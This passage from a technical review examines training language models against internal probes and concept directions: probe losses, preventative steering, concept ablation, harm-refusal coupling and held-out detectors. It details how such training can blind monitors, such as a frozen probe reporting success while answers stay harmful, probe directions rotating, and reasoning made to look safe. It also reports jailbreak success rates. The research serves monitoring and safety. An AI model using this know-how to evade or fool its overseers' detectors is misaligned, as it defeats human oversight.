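where $T$ is the set of tokens in those answers. The first term reaches zero once every token scores −1 or lower. The second, the KL divergence, penalises changes to the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions, and $\beta$ sets its weight. The table shows the results for a single linear probe. The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and comes from a judge model that rated the answers to 40 harmful requests. The last column is the AUROC of a new probe fitted after training.

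| Starting model | Probe during training | Harmfulness of answers | AUROC of a new probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | No training | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Mistral 7B | Frozen | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Mistral 7B | Updated | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| Mistral 7B | Restarted | 0.09 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3 8B, refusal removed | No training | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3 8B, refusal removed | Frozen | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3 8B, refusal removed | Updated | 0.22 | 0.90 |
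| Llama 3 8B, refusal removed | Restarted | 0.10 | 0.90 |

When the probe was frozen, its part of the loss fell to zero, but the answers stayed largely harmful. A developer watching only that probe would have wrongly concluded that the training had fully succeeded. The activations for harmful and harmless answers had both shifted in the same direction, which moved the harmful ones across the probe's fixed boundary, much as in the invented example.

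Updating the probe removes the benefit of such a shift, because the boundary moves with the activations. Both adaptive regimes made the answers far less harmful, but it's unclear from the data which is better. The updated Llama model scored 0.22 in this test and 0.35 in another evaluation on the same 40 requests, and that difference is larger than the one between the two regimes.

### What the model learned instead

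The new models rarely refused outright, so the term "natural refusals" overstates what they did. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses at the chosen checkpoints of the continuously updated runs. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model explained that a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other models, especially Mistral, produced broken text. One response to a request for fake customer reviews consisted of an introductory sentence and the numbers from 1 to 61.

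The models gave these responses because the loss penalises answers that resemble harmful text but doesn't specify what a good answer to a harmful request is, and the KL term covers only ordinary instructions. An empty or confused answer can therefore score as well on this loss as a thoughtful refusal. The models became less useful to someone seeking harmful instructions, but this is weak evidence that they had acquired better values.

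The same method gave more convincing results for honesty. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports training Qwen3-14B against deception probes and testing whether it contradicted its own stated beliefs under pressure. The share of honest answers rose from 47% to 63% with a single linear probe and to 75% with a set of them. The answers stayed coherent. For example, when a user demanded an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model invented whistleblowers, while a trained one said the animal was real.

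General abilities changed little, partly because the researchers only considered checkpoints that kept at least 95% of the original performance. The larger drawback was that the method's effect was fragile. After further training on 400 harmless conversations, one probe-trained Llama model's harmfulness score rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while the original Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had ordinary safety training, went from 0.11 to 0.12. A developer who used this method early in post-training could easily lose its effect in a later stage.

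### Does the harm signal really survive?

The paper concludes that training against probes need not undermine later monitoring, because a probe fitted after training works about as well as one fitted before. This is good evidence that training did not erase the model's internal distinction between harmful and harmless text. But the main test uses labelled answers from an existing dataset, not the trained model's own. A probe can detect harm in those answers and still miss it in the harmful answers the model itself writes. To test for this, the researchers would need to collect the harmful answers that the trained models still give and measure how many of them a new probe catches.

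In a harmless dessert recipe, a new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The paper presents this as evidence that the harmful concept is still detectable, but the scores look more like a response to wording. For honesty, new probes had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 on data like their training data, but only 0.69 to 0.72 on the test that measured the improvement in honesty, compared with 0.73 before training.

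Even a perfect new probe would not fix a monitor that relies on fixed directions, such as the one from Nghiem and colleagues. The updated and restarted probes turned by up to about 90 degrees during training. Some of this rotation may be noise from refitting, but it is much more than the 35 degrees Tsatsos found between base models and their ordinary successors, for which the old probes still ranked prompts about as well. After a large rotation, readings along the old direction are no longer a reliable record of change.

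### Adding the unwanted direction during training

Several methods use a direction in training without asking the model to lower its reading. The persona vector work of Chen and colleagues introduced preventative steering, which seems backwards at first. The developer adds the evil vector $e$ to the activations while the model trains,

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha e$$

and stops adding it afterwards. Suppose a set of bad examples would be easiest to predict if the evil reading rose from 0 to 3. Adding 3 along the vector supplies the rise, so training has little reason to produce it by changing the model's parameters. When the developer removes the vector, the reading returns to about 0. If the developer adds 5 instead, training has a reason to push the model's own reading down to −2.

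*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) tested this on datasets of insecure code and of bad legal, medical and security advice. In supervised fine-tuning, training with the evil vector active prevented emergent misalignment well, and the answers stayed coherent. But it made the model worse at learning the narrow behaviour in the data, and in reinforcement learning it could stop the model from learning a harmless task at all. This may be because a model in reinforcement learning has to learn from answers it writes while the vector is active.

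The best method overall in their comparison mixed in ordinary examples that misaligned models predict much worse than aligned ones do, after filtering out refusals. It used no internal direction, so the persona vectors can still be used for monitoring. With preventative steering, the training itself may have lowered the reading along the evil vector, so a low reading afterwards is no longer independent evidence.

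The sign of the steering matters, because steering away from a misalignment direction during training can increase misalignment. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) steered models this way while training all their parameters on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28% in Qwen2.5-32B and from about 24% to 50% in the 7-billion-parameter version. Steering with random directions did not cause a rise. A likely explanation is that training compensates for whatever the developer adds, so subtracting the direction leads training to restore it.

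### Hiding the direction from training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the unwanted directions from the activations during training and leaves them alone afterwards. If the columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, the activation and its gradient become

$$h' = h - VV^\top h, \qquad \nabla_h L(h') = (I - VV^\top)\,\nabla_{h'}L$$

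The gradient at that layer has no component along $V$, so the loss does not directly push the reading up or down. This makes the method more attractive for monitoring than a penalty on the reading, although the reading can still change as a side effect of other updates.

According to Drake and Eberstadt, Casademunt and colleagues reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. They found the directions with principal component analysis and sparse autoencoders and chose those whose interpretation matched the unwanted concept, so the method can protect only against a concept that somebody has identified.

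How much training with these directions harms other abilities depends on what else the directions represent. For example, removing the persona subspace that Nadaf identified also blocked the narrow behaviour in the training data. In another experiment, Nadaf prevented parameter updates from using directions that several misaligned models shared. This reduced broad misalignment only modestly and greatly weakened the model's ability to portray a bad author on request, an ability a novelist might want.

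Timing also matters. When Nadaf removed the subspace from the activations of an already misaligned model, misalignment fell by only 36%. After Nadaf edited the subspace out of the weights instead, the behaviour returned at the same steering strength as in the unedited model, and about 97% of the newly extracted direction lay inside the subspace that the edit was meant to remove. A developer who checked only that the edit had been applied would have wrongly concluded that the problem was gone.

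### Joining harm to refusal

*HARC* starts from the finding that models represent harm and refusal separately, and trains them to activate both on harmful prompts. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine between the harm direction and the activation at the end of the instruction, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the cosine between the refusal direction and the activation at the end of the formatted input. The loss on a harmful prompt is

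$$L_h = \max(0,\ m-p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\ m-p_{\text{ref}})$$

so both readings must reach a margin $m$. On a harmless prompt, neither should be positive. The method applies the same rule to the first 32 tokens of the answer, since some jailbreaks hide the harm in the prompt but the model's activations reveal it once the answer begins. It also trains on example refusals, limits changes on harmless prompts with a KL penalty, and recomputes the directions every 200 steps.

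The average success rate of four kinds of jailbreak fell from 43.0% to 9.2% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 63.2% to 13.3% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Average scores on five tests of general ability hardly changed, and false refusals of harmless questions that sound alarming fell from 10.9% to 3.5% in Llama. Ordinary supervised training on the same data lowered Llama's jailbreak success rate to 15.7% but raised false refusals to 23.9%. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coupling, because the ordinary training also lacked the KL penalty.

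The method works poorly when the model only weakly represents the harm. Attacks that disguise a request as a coding task still succeeded 29% of the time in Llama, down from 35%. The protection also disappeared after fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples.

"Coupling" is a slightly misleading name, because the loss adds separate terms for the harm and refusal signals. It rewards the model for producing both together but doesn't require the harm signal to cause the refusal. After training, the harm and refusal directions were much more similar in the trained layers, which makes it harder to detect a model that recognises harm but helps anyway. Since the training rewards a high harm reading on harmful prompts, a later high reading on similar prompts shows little more than that the training worked.

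### Would a separate detector solve the problem?

One compromise is to train with one detector and keep another only for monitoring. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tried this on the base model Gemma-3-1B, which they trained to reply less toxically to toxic comments. Before training, 23% of its replies were toxic. They fitted several probes on different samples, kept two out of training, and fitted two new ones afterward. In their DPO experiment, the probes only selected the least and most toxic of five answers, so the model got no direct reward for changing the activations the probes read. For comparison, they also selected answers with a classifier that reads only the text.

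| What selected the answers | Toxic replies after DPO | AUROC, held-back probes | AUROC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The held-back probes did worst when training used no probes at all. Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO with probes encourages the model to preserve the features that distinguish the answers. Their results are noisy and come from one run per condition, so the ranking may not hold. Still, keeping a detector out of training doesn't guarantee it will stay accurate. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports a similar problem for monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Training only on final outputs can make the reasoning look safe too, even though the monitor plays no part in training.

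In the supervised experiment, Wehner and Fritz added a probe's score directly to the loss. Toxicity after training on toxic comments was 35%, compared with 38% without the penalty. The held-back probes had AUROCs of 0.943 to 0.947, no better than the 0.942 to 0.958 of the probes used in training. How a detector is used in training may therefore matter more than whether another is held back. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), from the research group FAR.AI, likewise reports that training with lie detectors reduces deception, provided that the detector catches a large share of lies, the model learns from answers it did not just write itself, and a strong KL penalty keeps it close to the original.

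The separate detector's threshold can also fail without any change in AUROC. If training shifts all activations by 4 against the training probe's direction, and the separate detector's direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the probe's, the separate detector's reading falls by 2 for every text. The texts keep the same ranking, so AUROC stays the same, but harmful texts may no longer trigger an alarm. A detector that uses another layer, other training texts or a different method would probably share fewer weaknesses with the training probe. It would still need recalibrating on labelled examples, and its readings would need checking against the model's behaviour.

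A separate detector can also become a training signal if developers use it to choose between versions of a model. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally harmful versions and keeps the one with the lowest detector reading. If the readings vary randomly along a bell curve, the chosen version will score about 1.9 standard deviations below the average, although it is no safer than the others. The detector is more useful for deciding which versions need closer behavioural testing than for deciding which one to keep.
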